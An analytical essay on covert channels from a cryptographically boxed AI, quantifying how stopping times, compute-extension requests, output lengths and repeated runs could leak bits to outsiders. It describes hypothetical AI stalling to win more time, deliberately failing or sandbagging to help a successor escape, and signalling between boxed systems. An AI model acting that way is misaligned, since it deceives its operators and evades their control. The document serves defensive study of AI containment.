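Moskowitz and Miller (1992), in *The Channel Capacity of a Certain Noisy Timing Channel*, calculated the effect of such delays in a simple case. One user of a shared computer, the receiver, repeatedly sends it the same request. Another user, the sender, leaves the request alone to signal a 0 or slows it down to signal a 1. The reply takes at least one clock tick for a 0 and at least two for a 1. Other users add a random delay. If the receiver has no reply after two ticks, it records a 1 and sends the next request.

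A 1 always arrives correctly, but a 0 looks like a 1 whenever the random delay is longer than one tick. Without random delays, the capacity is 0.694 bits per tick, the same as for runs of one and two units. When the delay averages one tick, the receiver misreads 37% of the zeros, and the formulas in the paper give a capacity of about 0.24 bits per tick, which is about two thirds lower.

This kind of noise makes little difference to what the operator sees. A thousand steps may take longer when the evaluator is busy with other work, but the program still halts at the same step, so an operator who checks the flag after every thousand steps gets the same answers as on an idle machine. The noise affects only people who have to rely on a clock, so the noiseless figures apply to what the operator sees.

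An outsider may see stopping times even less directly, for example if finished runs go to a reviewer who handles them one at a time, and the outsider sees only when the reviewer finishes each one. Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, studied communication through this kind of queue. The sender chooses when packets join the queue, the server takes a random time to process each packet, and the receiver sees when they leave.

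Their best-known result concerns exponential service times, for which the expected remaining wait is the same however long the server has already spent on a packet. The capacity is then 1/e nats, or about 0.53 bits, per mean service time. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. If the reviewer takes a day on average, the sender can get at most about half a bit per day past the reviewer.

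A later proof by Sundaresan and Verdú (2006), in *Capacity of Queues Via Point-Process Channels*, helps to explain the number. Departures occur at random at a steady average rate while the queue holds at least one packet, and otherwise there are none, so the sender is in effect turning a random source on and off. If the source is always on, the receiver sees only the server's own randomness, and if it is hardly ever on, the receiver sees almost nothing. When the source is on for a fraction p of the time, the information rate is p × ln(1/p) nats per mean service time. This rate peaks at 1/e when p is also 1/e, or about 37%.

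An operator who knows only that a review takes a day on average cannot conclude that the leak is at most 0.53 bits per day. That figure assumes exponential service times, which give the lowest capacity of all service times with the same mean. If every review took exactly a day, the gaps between departures could reproduce the sender's timing perfectly, and only the resolution of the outsider's clock would limit the leak.

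The model also gives the sender more freedom than a boxed system has. As *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels* (Sundaresan and Verdú, 2000) describes it, the packets are identical, the queue starts empty, and the server takes packets in order of arrival and never idles while one is waiting. The sender may add a packet at any instant, whereas a boxed system can halt only at the end of a step and only once per run. If the delays are exponential, these restrictions can only reduce the capacity. The operator might also wait for each review to finish before starting the next run, which would let the boxed system know when the last result had left the queue. Anantharam and Verdú show that such feedback does not raise the capacity when service is exponential, but *Bits through Queues with Feedback*, by Aptel and Tchamkerten, gives a condition on the service times under which it does.

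The 2000 paper also considers a server that adds delays to disrupt the signal. If the normal service times are exponential and the added delays have the same average length, the sender can still achieve half the original rate. The proof assumes the server does not know exactly which code the sender and receiver use.

The queueing results describe long series of packets, in which a good code can correct errors. A single run halts only once, and a random delay acts much like a coarser clock. An exponential delay with mean m blurs the stopping time about as much as checking for a halt once every 2.7m. A run that may stop at any time during a day conveys about 9 bits on average to an outsider who learns of the halt after a random delay averaging one minute, compared with 10.5 bits to an operator who checks every minute.

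## Requests for more computing time

The operator can decide from the halt flag whether to keep running an unfinished program, or can also let the boxed system ask for more time. Near the end of its allotted time, the program sets another hidden bit, the request flag, and may include the amount of extra time requested and the reason. The evaluator sends these encrypted values to the operator, who decrypts them and grants or refuses the extension. The encrypted state can stay in storage in the meantime, so a program granted an extension resumes where it stopped.

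Operators want an AI to be able to request more computing time because nobody can work out the right budget in advance for every program. If a procedure could predict how long any program would run, we could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then runs one step longer than predicted, or stops at once if the prediction is that it will run forever. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure can exist. This is a version of the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be unsolvable in 1936.

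The running times of some programs can still be predicted, but mostly those of simple ones. Haeberlen, Pierce and Narayan studied databases that run queries written by strangers in *Differential Privacy Under Fire* (2011). They noted that working out from a program's code how its running time depends on its data had proved difficult except in very simple programming languages. They suggested that people time their queries on test data and add a margin of, say, 10%. The operator of a boxed AI could likewise time it on practice problems, but the AI could work slowly on those problems to get a larger time budget.

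In the earlier example of an encrypted run, each step took ten seconds, so a ten-day limit allows 86,400 steps. If a program is searching for a proof and has covered nine tenths of the cases by the tenth day, it needs little more than one extra day, and stopping it would waste the first ten. The program may have a record of its progress, but the operator sees only ciphertexts and so does not know how close it is to finishing.

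### Four ways to ask

Suppose a run has ten checkpoints and the operator sees and grants every request. This assumption gives the maximum information the system could send, because a refusal ends the run early and leaves the system with fewer choices.

| What the system can do at each checkpoint | Possible views | Limit for the run |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Ask for more time, or let the run end | 10 + 1 = 11 | 3.5 bits |
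| (b) Raise the flag or not, while the run continues anyway | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10 bits |
| (c) Ask for one of eight amounts, or let the run end | 1 + 8 + 8² + … + 8¹⁰ ≈ 1.2 billion | 30.2 bits |
| (d) Ask and give a reason of 200 characters, or let the run end | slightly more than 27²⁰⁰⁰ | about 9,510 bits |

Design (a) has the same 11 views as a stopping time with ten checkpoints, because a program that asks to continue looks just like one that has not yet halted.

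An operator might choose design (b) for early warning of which programs are likely to overrun. The flag is still a single bit, but the run no longer ends if the system leaves it unset, so the system can choose again at every checkpoint. This allows 2¹⁰ patterns, which can carry almost three times as many bits.

In design (c), a run with one request can go eight ways, a run with two can go 8 × 8 ways, and so on up to 8¹⁰ ways for ten requests. Adding the single view with no request gives a total of (8¹¹ − 1)/7 = 1,227,133,513 views. If each extension can only be short or long, there are still 2,047 views, or 11 bits, compared with 3.5 bits when every extension has the same length. Someone who sees only how long the machine ran learns much less. If each extension is one to eight days, the total is a whole number of days from 0 to 80, which makes 81 possibilities, or 6.3 bits.

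The figure for design (d) is based on an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. Each character then carries at most log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits, so a 200-character reason carries at most about 951 bits. Readable English would carry less, but still far more than the other designs. If the AI instead had to choose one of four standard reasons along with one of the eight amounts, it would have 32 possible requests at each checkpoint and could send about 50 bits over the run.

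Reading the requests afterwards will not show whether they contained a message. The US National Computer Security Center made the same point about covert channels in general in a 1993 guide from *The Rainbow Books* series. An auditor often cannot tell covert use of a system from innocent use, and cannot recover what leaked if the sender encrypted it first. According to the guide, the only patterns an auditor can safely dismiss as noise are unbroken strings of zeros or ones. A system that asks for more time at checkpoints 2, 3, 5 and 9 may be sending a message, or it may have needed the time.

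### What the boxed system learns from a grant

A request for more computing time gets a reply, whereas a stopping time only sends information out of the box. If the boxed system is still running after the checkpoint, it can infer that the operator said yes, even without receiving a message. It cannot tell how long the operator took to decide unless the operator gives the program a clock, because its encrypted state does not change while in storage.

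How much the system learns from a grant depends on how uncertain it was about the operator's decision. A grant it was sure to get provides no information, while one it thought had an even chance provides one bit. If the operator picks one of eight extension lengths, each grant can carry up to three bits into the box. The system must know its remaining budget to tell when to ask, so it also finds out how much it received.

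Suppose the AI asks for eight days of computing time and gets two, then asks for three and gets three. It now has some idea of what this operator considers reasonable and can choose its next request accordingly. It would learn more from a refusal, but a refusal ends the run, so a later run could use that information only if the operator gave it a record of the refusal.

These replies help the boxed system cope with having no code agreed with anyone outside. They do not raise the limits in the table, which already count every series of requests the operator could see. *The Rainbow Books* describe a covert channel as having up to three parts. One carries the data, one lets the sender signal that data is ready, and one lets the receiver signal that it has read the data. A program that asks for more time and gets it receives this last signal, which a program that can only halt never does, because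 the grant shows that the operator has read the flag and how the operator responded.

Grants can also carry messages between boxed systems that share a reserve of computing time. One system requests either all the remaining time or none, and another then requests an hour. If the operator refuses because the reserve is empty, the second system's run ends early, and anyone watching it learns that the first system took everything. If the operator grants the hour, both the observer and the second system learn that the first system requested nothing.

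Security engineers call this a resource-exhaustion channel. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* gives the example of a server with a limited queue, which one client can fill and another can check. In the 1993 guide's example, the sender either fills the last place in a Unix system's table of open files or leaves it free, and the receiver tries to open a file. Sending one bit this way takes about 21 milliseconds, which gives the guide's estimated maximum of about 47 bits per second. An operator who answered requests once a day would greatly slow such a channel but not close it. Giving each system its own fixed reserve of computing time would close it, but some of that time would go unused.

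### The captive inventor

A request also prompts a person to make a decision, so its effect may have little to do with the number of bits it carries. In design (a), raising a single flag can get the AI another ten days of computing. The operator decided beforehand what the flag means and set up a procedure for acting on it, whereas a message hidden in a stopping time has no effect until somebody decodes it.

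A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* described how a prisoner might exploit such a procedure. A dictator captures an inventor and orders him to build a superweapon. The inventor could do it in a week, but expects the dictator to kill him afterwards. He therefore says that the job is very hard, produces impressive prototypes and keeps asking for more resources. He makes just enough apparent progress to stay alive, hoping to build something that helps him escape or to survive until a rescuer comes. If neither happens, he has at least wasted the dictator's money. The commenter suspected that a boxed AI would do the same.

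Others replied that the comparison did not fit Christiano's box. One pointed out that the AI "can't communicate with its jailers at all", so they cannot tell whether it is working. Another noted that the dictator would not be checking on progress, so faking it would be pointless. A third said that the box destroys the AI after a fixed time, and that most of the inventor's tactics need far more contact with the outside than the one bit the AI can send.

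These replies are convincing for a box with no requests, but each relies on a feature that a request procedure removes. The flag lets the system claim that it needs more time, a stated reason lets it report progress, and the extension postpones the fixed end. Design (a) gives the system only the flag and the extension, but these may be enough, since an operator who has already given a problem ten days may be reluctant to abandon it to save one more day.

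The inventor's strategy also requires a motive. A system whose only goal is to solve the problem has no reason to stall, so one that stalls must have some other use for the time. It cannot act on the world while its computation stays encrypted, so the most obvious use is to improve its eventual output, for example by searching for the valid answer that best serves its own goals. The operator cannot tell from the flag whether this is happening, because a slow, honest program raises it in the same way as a fast one that is stalling.

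### Running out of time as a request

Removing the request flag does not help much if the operator usually responds to an unfinished run by trying again with a bigger budget. Suppose the operator allows one day, then ten days if that fails, then a hundred. The system may deliver its answer in the first run, the second, the third or never, which gives four views and a limit of 2 bits. With ten runs there would be 11 views, as in design (a), because each unfinished run works as a request for more time.

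The system can exploit this habit even though each run starts afresh, with no memory of earlier ones. It needs only a rule such as "never answer before day eleven". A program that follows this rule fails with one day and with ten, so the operator gives it a hundred. If the system is told its budget and has information that the operator always begins with one day, it can infer from a hundred-day budget that two earlier runs failed.

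This is why a commenter in the 2010 discussion thought that a hostile AI might do best to fail. A second system of similar design would be much more likely to share its goals than any friendly AI it might have produced. The box can stop a system from passing off a wrong answer, but it cannot prevent deliberate failure because it has no way to make the system give a right one.

Failing in this way makes sense only for a system that cares about what happens after its own run. Christiano considered this in a follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), where the operator rewards a boxed system for solving a problem and punishes it for failing. He worried that the system might accept the punishment if its failure made it easier for a later AI to escape and it trusted that AI to reward it many times over. It would then be critical that the system cared most about whether the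 reward or the punishment came first. He also considered destroying all information about what the system wanted, so that no later AI could reward it, but thought this completely impractical unless advanced AI was still very far away.

Some commenters on the follow-up argued that separate systems could cooperate without contact by predicting one another. Christiano at first replied that a system that suffers its worst possible fate gains nothing from favours done later. He later added a note to the post saying that his scheme "doesn't work at all", and credited two commenters with showing why. It is therefore uncertain whether a system would sacrifice its own run for a successor. A system that explicitly asks for more time sacrifices nothing, because it receives the time itself. An operator who cannot avoid giving out extra time should therefore worry more about extensions during a run than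 about reruns, provided that the operator destroys the system between runs.

### Rules fixed before the run

The operator can settle the answers to all requests in advance instead of judging each request on its merits. Research on databases shows why the timing of the decision matters. Haeberlen and colleagues studied databases with a privacy budget, which limits how much the answers may reveal about any one person. Each query uses up some of the budget, and the database refuses further queries when the budget is gone.

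One such system, PINQ, worked out how much of the budget a query used while the query was running. An attacker could therefore write a query that searched for an embarrassing record and, if it found one, ran a second query that used up more of the budget. The answer could be harmless, because the attacker only had to check how much of the budget was left. The researchers confirmed this by altering a test program, supplied with PINQ, that counted how many lines of a file contained a semicolon. Their version ran an extra count whenever it found a line with certain text, which reduced the remaining budget.

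Another system, Airavat, was safe from this attack because it calculated the charge before the query started. But if a query attempted to change a shared variable, Airavat rejected the whole query as unsafe and withheld the result, so an attacker could still leak a bit through whether a query was refused. Haeberlen and colleagues built Fuzz, which calculates the charge from the query's code alone, so the data cannot affect it.

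The operator of a boxed AI cannot copy this exactly, because a program's code does not show how much time it will need. But the operator can decide in advance how much time to give. Lampson proposed something similar for the bill in his confinement problem. The customer would calculate the amount from the vendor's published terms and fix it beforehand, as with a purchase order, and the service could reject the job if the amount was too low. If the operator rents machines, prepaying for a block of time also keeps extensions off the invoice.

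A fixed rule might give every run ten days and up to four extensions of two days each. A simple program grants each extension automatically, and nobody decrypts a requested amount or a reason. If the boxed system knows the rule, it learns nothing new from a grant. Because the operator no longer judges requests, the system has nobody to persuade and cannot learn what the operator finds convincing. Two systems under this rule also cannot signal to each other through refusals, as long as each has its own reserve of computing time.

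The system can still choose how many extensions to take. The run may end on day 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18, and these five possible outcomes can convey at most 2.3 bits. The system can also take all four extensions even if it doesn't need them, so the operator should plan to pay for 18 days. In effect, the rule sets a budget of 18 days and lets the system stop early on any of four dates. The halt flag could give the system the same choice without any requests, unless every run lasted the full 18 days.

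The rule's drawback is that a program that needs 19 days will fail, however good the reasons for giving it more time. An operator will most want to make an exception in such a case, and a system like the captive inventor would try to seem close to success on day 18. An operator who sometimes makes exceptions is deciding case by case again, so the limit of 2.3 bits no longer applies.

The rule must also cover what happens after a failure, or the operator regains discretion when deciding whether to run the program again. In Christiano's follow-up post, the filter between the system and the operator accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten. After a failure, the operator asks a new system about a longer proof, but the failure does not extend the ten-minute limit. Christiano's withdrawal of the reward scheme does not affect this part of the design,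 because the time limit does not depend on the system's goals.

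## The length of the output

A boxed system with a fixed time budget can still vary how much it writes. If the text stays encrypted, its length may be all that an observer sees, and the system can use that length to send a message. If the operator reads the text, the length adds almost nothing to what the system can already tell them.

An encrypted run hides the length of the output for the same reason it hides the stopping time. The evaluator cannot tell where the hidden text ends, so it returns all the space the operator set aside for output, including any part the program left blank. The length becomes visible when someone with the key has the blank part removed. Operators have a reason to do this, because encrypted blank space takes a lot of storage and bandwidth. FHE ciphertexts are much larger than the data they hide (the toy scheme needed a four-digit number for a single bit).

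The length also becomes visible if the operator decrypts an answer and forwards it under ordinary encryption. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that an encrypted message on the internet is as long as the original plus a small constant. An invoice that charges by length would also reveal the length, like the bill in Lampson's confinement problem.

### Two limits

Suppose the output can have any length from 0 to L bits, and an observer sees only the length. There are L + 1 possible views, so the limit is

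log₂(L + 1) bits.

The length of an output of up to one mebibyte (8,388,608 bits) can carry 23 bits. The limit falls to 20 bits if outputs consist of whole bytes, and to 16 if the cipher rounds the length up to a multiple of 16 bytes. As with stopping times, doubling the maximum length adds only one bit.

An observer who reads the output can distinguish far more messages. There is one string of length 0, and there are two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, which gives

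1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴸ = 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1

strings of at most L bits. The limit is therefore just under L + 1 bits. If every output had to be exactly L bits long, there would be 2ᴸ strings and the limit would be L bits, so letting the length vary adds less than one bit. When L is 3, for example, there are 15 strings instead of 8, or 3.9 bits instead of 3.

Letting the sender vary the length of a readable text adds at most one bit to what the text can carry, even for a mebibyte of text, whose length could carry 23 bits by itself. The bits from different parts of a view add up only if the sender can choose the parts independently, and anyone who has the text can already work out its length. Any string of at most L bits can be converted to one of exactly L + 1 bits by writing a 1 after it and then adding zeros until it is long enough. Removing the zeros at the end and the last 1 recovers the original, so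 a text with a fixed length of L + 1 bits can carry everything that a text of any length up to L bits can.

An operator who reads a mebibyte of text from an untrusted program should worry about the text rather than its length. Length matters most when the operator keeps the content encrypted, withholds it, or uses a filter that lets only one answer through.

### When only one answer can pass

The 1-bit limit on Christiano's scheme, for a problem with exactly one correct answer, assumes that nobody sees how long the encrypted output is.

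Suppose the operator asks for the smaller prime factor of 8,051, which is 83 × 97. The only correct answer is 83. The system can write up to 1,024 characters. The checking program ignores any blanks after the number, and the operator decrypts either 83 or nothing.

If the operator trims each encrypted output to the length the system chose, the output's size becomes visible. A correct output can be 83 alone or 83 followed by up to 1,022 blanks, which gives 1,023 possible lengths. A wrong output can have any length from 0 to 1,024 characters, which adds 1,025 more possibilities. The total is 2,048 views, or 11 bits, although the operator still never reads anything except 83.

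The operator could set the checking program to reject extra blanks. A correct answer would then have only one possible length, but a wrong one would still have 1,025, so the limit would be log₂ 1,026, or about 10 bits. The system would have to fail at the task to send anything other than the correct answer. But to get back to 1 bit, the operator must also hide the lengths of rejected outputs, for example by making every output the same size.

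The same problem arises when an operator only wants to know whether a theorem has a proof. The operator can decrypt the checker's verdict and leave the proof encrypted. But proofs can contain unnecessary steps, so if the proof's length is visible, the system can send a message by choosing that length.

### What eavesdroppers learn from lengths

Researchers have measured how much a network eavesdropper can learn from lengths in the encrypted traffic of language models. The lengths leaked information through a side channel while the models answered ordinary questions. These studies show how informative lengths can be, but they are not evidence that any model has used them to send a message.

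*Whisper Leak* cites research on an attack that needs only the total length of a reply. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the number of tokens in a translation depends on the language. Since the model produces tokens one after another, an eavesdropper can estimate their number from the time the reply takes, and use it to guess the language. *Time Will Tell* (2024) reports tests of this attack on three translation models, using timings from 50 samples. When the attack identified the language as Chinese or Russian, it was right every time. When it identified the language as Spanish, it was right 52% to 68% of the time, depending on the model.

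For an ordinary language model, output length and running time carry much of the same information. An operator who hides one has to hide the other too, but should count the shared information only once when estimating the total leak.

Many services reveal much more than the total length of the output because they send each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message. The sentence "I have an itchy rash." would appear as the lengths 1, 5, 3, 6, 5 and 1, counting each space as part of the word after it.

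If a sender is free to choose the length of each token, the series of token lengths can carry much more information than the total length. Suppose a reply has 220 tokens and each can be one to eight characters long. The series of lengths can then carry up to 220 × 3 = 660 bits. The total length can be anything from 220 to 1,760 characters, so it has 1,541 possible values and can carry up to 10.6 bits.

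#### Reconstructing replies from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, tried to recover the text of chatbot replies from their token lengths. Many different sentences can fit the same lengths. "She has a ____ and a _____", with a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun missing, has at least 795,600 grammatical completions. But chatbots often use the same phrases, so the researchers trained a language model on a large collection of chatbot replies to turn lengths back into sentences. A second model reconstructed each sentence after the first, using the previous sentence as context.

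On 10,000 test replies from GPT-4, the attack recovered the topic of 54.5% of first sentences and 38% of whole replies. These figures depend on a generous definition of success. One reconstruction about foods that help with weight loss and inflammation counted as a success, though the original sentence was about foods that help with mental focus and productivity. The attack reproduced 13.8% of first sentences exactly, but only 0.3% of whole replies.

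On captured network traffic, the success rate for first sentences was between 30% and 53% for the browser versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot and for OpenAI's marketplace of custom chatbots. It was 17.7% for OpenAI's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. As defences, Weiss and colleagues suggested adding random padding to each message, sending tokens in larger groups, or sending the whole reply at once. They did not test these defences, but the result for paired tokens suggests that grouping helps.

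Cloudflare's service was among those affected, and the company began adding random padding as soon as it learned of the attack. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), several providers have since made this particular attack ineffective through padding and grouping.

#### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise one sensitive topic among many conversations. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 language models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on unseen versions of the question.

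The researchers scored the classifiers on how many of the target conversations they found and how few false alarms they raised. A perfect classifier would score 100%, and guessing about 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored at least 97%. (The paper's text gives 98%, but its table of results supports 97%.) The lowest score was 71%.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find a fifth of the target conversations without any false alarms. This projection is much less certain than the scores, because a classifier that wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000 could easily make no mistakes on a test set of this size. In the projected setting, that classifier would raise about five false alarms for every target conversation it found, so only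 about 17% of its alarms would be right. McDonald and Bar Or also advise caution about these projections.

They tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was especially resistant to them:

| Defence | Provider | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages at random intervals | OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

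Grouping worked much better on most of the other models tested. Fake messages didn't slow the reply but typically doubled or tripled the traffic. None of the defences stopped the attack completely, but even a small drop in its accuracy matters when the target is rare, because false alarms soon outnumber correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or thought random padding probably made the attack impractical with current methods.

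After the problem was reported in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes or did not reply. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes random characters that the service adds to streamed messages by default. Customers who trust their network can switch off this padding to save bandwidth.

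*NetEcho* (2025) disputes that such defences are enough. It reports that existing measures in seven deployments did not prevent leakage, and that a new attack recovered both questions and replies with an average success rate of 95%. This does not contradict *SkillWatermark*, whose claim concerns only the 2024 attack. The new attack combines several features of the traffic instead of relying on token lengths alone, so a defence against the older attack may not stop it.

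Another side channel comes from speculative decoding, a technique in which a system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the correct guesses. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an eavesdropper tried to identify which of 50 questions a user had asked. With little randomness in the replies, the attack was right 78% to 100% of the time, depending on the decoding method. With more randomness, it was right 24% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

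#### Total length and the pattern of messages

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) compared the information in a reply's total size with the information in its pattern. They sent each of 60 prompts to each of ten open models 100 times. The prompts fell into six categories, including summarising, writing code and solving mathematical problems. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the category of prompts it had not been trained on.

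From the encrypted replies alone, it was right 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. With only the total volume of the reply, it was right 37.1% of the time. Removing the volume from the full set of measurements barely changed its accuracy, because the sizes and timing of the individual messages already contained the same information.

The difference was larger when the task was to identify which of the ten models had written the reply. The total volume gave 23.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, while the sizes of bursts (runs of consecutive messages in one direction) gave 86.9%. Pouryousef and colleagues estimated that burst sizes revealed 3.02 of the 3.32 bits needed to identify one model out of ten.

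The study also tested two simple countermeasures against identifying the model. Adding instructions before and after the prompt reduced the accuracy of identification from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the amount of randomness in the replies reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. The researchers ran the models on their own server and sent each piece of text as a separate message, so these results do not show how well commercial providers' fixes work.

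Of the defences Weiss and colleagues suggest, the best for a boxed AI is to send the whole output at once, so that an observer sees only one length. Commercial services avoid this because users want to see a reply as it appears, but someone who has waited days for a boxed system to finish has little reason to care. How much the system can convey through that one length depends on how precisely it can control the length.

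### How precisely language models control length

*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely 26 language models could match specified text lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words in English or characters in Chinese. The tasks included answering questions, summarising documents and writing stories. When the models were asked for an exact length, OpenAI's o3-mini came closest, missing by 13% on average. Eighteen of the others had average errors between 19% and 40%. One model trained to write long texts missed by 506%.

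Most models did reasonably well on short texts, but none did consistently well at 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, over 10% of replies on average stopped early, refused the task or otherwise avoided writing the full text.

One reason is that the models are poor at tracking how much they have written. When Zhang and colleagues asked them how many words they had written, their answers were often wrong. One model gave the number in the instructions, regardless of how much it had written. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote a draft, counted the words and revised it. This helped with short texts but not with long ones. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three small open models, whose errors in estimating and controlling length grew as the texts became longer.

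To see what such errors cost a sender, suppose it aims for n words and may miss by a fraction e in either direction. The observer can tell two targets apart only if their possible results do not overlap, so each target must be at least

(1 + e)/(1 − e)

times the one before. With an error of 13%, this ratio is 1.13/0.87, or about 1.30. Starting at 16 words, the next targets are about 21, 27 and 35 words, and only 24 targets fit between 16 and 8,192.

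| Largest error | Distinguishable lengths from 16 to 8,192 words | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,177 | 13.0 bits |
| 1% | 312 | 8.3 bits |
| 13% | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| 30% | 11 | 3.5 bits |

Raising the maximum length also helps an imprecise sender much less than a precise one. If the sender could hit every length exactly, doubling the maximum to 16,384 words would add one bit. With an error of 13%, doubling it adds only three target lengths, or about 0.17 bits.

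The calculation treats 13% as the largest error, but in *LIFEBench* it was the average. If a reliable signal had to allow for errors twice as large, only 12 lengths would remain, or 3.6 bits. But some of the error is predictable. Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to write too much when the target was short and too little when it was long. An observer who knows this can correct for it, so only the unpredictable error reduces the capacity.

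Training can also improve a model's control of length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning to a length given in the prompt, so that users could trade accuracy against computation. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes the same method in a different model, with five reasoning budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The developers trained it for about 300 steps to match the requested length and another 100 to use fewer tokens where possible. Developers may therefore improve a model's control of length for reasons unrelated to covert messages.

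A boxed system that can run even a short program may not need this skill, because it can count its words exactly or add a chosen number of blanks, as in the factoring example. The errors in *LIFEBench* come from models writing without such a program, and most of those models are now well behind the best available. An operator who lets the length vary from 16 to 8,192 words should therefore assume a leak of 13 bits, even if the system has missed every length target in testing.

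## Leakage over many runs, and how many bits are too many

An observer can combine a run's stopping time with the length of its output, and can compare one run with the next. An operator therefore needs one limit for everything an observer sees in a single run, and another for everything that observer sees across all runs.

### Adding the channels

Suppose a run lasts up to a day, with hourly checkpoints, and the visible length of its output can take 1,024 values. There are 25 possible stopping outcomes, including never halting, so there are at most 25 × 1,024 = 25,600 views. The limit is

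log₂ 25,600 ≈ 14.6 bits.

This equals the 4.6 bits for the stopping time plus the 10 bits for the length. The sum is exact only if the system can combine any stopping time with any length, and often it can't. For example, if an unfinished run returns no output, there are 24 × 1,024 + 1 = 24,577 views, which still rounds to 14.6 bits.

The difference is larger when writing takes time. Suppose a system has four hours, can write at most one page an hour, and always writes at least one page. It can stop after one hour with one page, after two hours with one or two pages, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 views instead of 16, or 3.3 bits instead of 4. If it always wrote exactly one page an hour, the stopping time would determine the length, and the limit would be 2 bits.

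The sum of the separate limits is therefore always a safe upper limit. But checking each channel separately for suspicious patterns can miss a message that lies only in how the channels relate. For example, stopping times and output lengths may each look random, even though odd-numbered stopping times occur with odd-numbered lengths more often than chance would predict. For the same reason, if one company can see when the machine stops and another can see how much the operator stores, the operator should treat them as a single observer unless they have no way to share what they see.

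### When runs add up

Two runs with 25,600 views each have 25,600² joint views, so their limits in bits add. The total first passes 256 bits after 18 runs, when it reaches 264. After 1,000 runs it is about 14,640 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes, roughly the length of a 300-word letter.

To send one long message in this way, the runs must work towards the same message, and the observer must keep a record of them. The sender might be one system that receives notes from its earlier runs, or a series of copies that each arrive at the same message independently, which is plausible if the copies are identical. Numbered tasks would help such copies, because each could work out which part to send.

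If the copies differ only in the random numbers they receive, none of them knows its place in the series, so the observer learns nothing from the order of the runs, only from which views occurred and how often. This reduces the limit for 18 runs from 264 bits to 211, and for 1,000 runs from about 14,640 to about 6,140. Shuffling the results before an outsider sees them limits what the outsider can learn in the same way.

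An outsider who sees only totals learns far less than one who sees each run's length. Suppose a hosting company charges by the hour and sends one invoice for 1,000 runs, each lasting between 1 and 24 hours. The total can be any whole number from 1,000 to 24,000 hours, which gives 23,001 possibilities, or 14.5 bits. Someone with a record of every run's length could get up to 4,585 bits.

Systems with unrelated aims may each send up to 14.6 bits, but those bits form many short messages instead of one long one. The operator usually can't tell whether different runs share an aim, so it is safer to count every run of the same or a similar system, including restarts after a failure.

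### The 1985 thresholds

The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, published in 1985, set security standards for computers that handle classified or sensitive information. One of its sections, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three rates:

| Rate | Advice | Leak in a day at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" | 1.08 megabytes |
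| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 10.8 kilobytes |
| 1 bit per 10 seconds | Systems should be able to audit anything faster, where possible | 1.08 kilobytes |

Many computer terminals of the time ran at about 100 bits per second, and the Department thought it wrong to call a system secure if secrets could leave it as fast as ordinary output. It set the threshold of 1 bit per second no lower because many slow channels were built deep into the design of these systems, and narrowing them often slowed the machine for legitimate users.

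By this standard, the one-day run in the example is harmless. Its rate of 14.6 bits a day is nearly 6,000 times lower than 1 bit per second, and far too low to need auditing.

But the thresholds suit someone protecting a large store of documents. At 1 bit per second, a thief would need 97 days to copy a mebibyte but just over four minutes to copy a 256-bit encryption key.

Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is, and they introduce a second measure, the "small message criterion". A boxed system that runs only once shows why this is needed. It may send 14.6 bits and then nothing more, so its long-run rate is zero even though the message got out.

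*A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement* similarly distinguishes two kinds of secure system. A small, fixed amount of leaked information is enough to compromise a "fixed-source" system, while a "continuous-source" system is compromised only if information leaks fast enough. A boxed AI is a fixed-source system if a short message from it could do serious harm. People who have thought about AI boxing disagree about how short that message could be.

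### One bit, 256 bits and a letter

A commenter on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* objected that even one bit is too much if the operators need it to be 1. This objection is about refusal, since a system, like a contractor, can always withhold an answer that its operator badly needs. No limit on leakage prevents this. The best protection is to decide before the run what to do if it fails, and not to depend on its success.

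A reader suggested to Terrisse, who tried to build the quantum version of the box, that 65,536 bits might be too few to persuade anyone to release a superintelligence. Terrisse pointed out that this is 8,192 characters of ordinary text, and thought it more than enough. He expected even 256 bits to be too many if people outside examined them thoroughly. The system in the example could send 256 bits in 18 runs.

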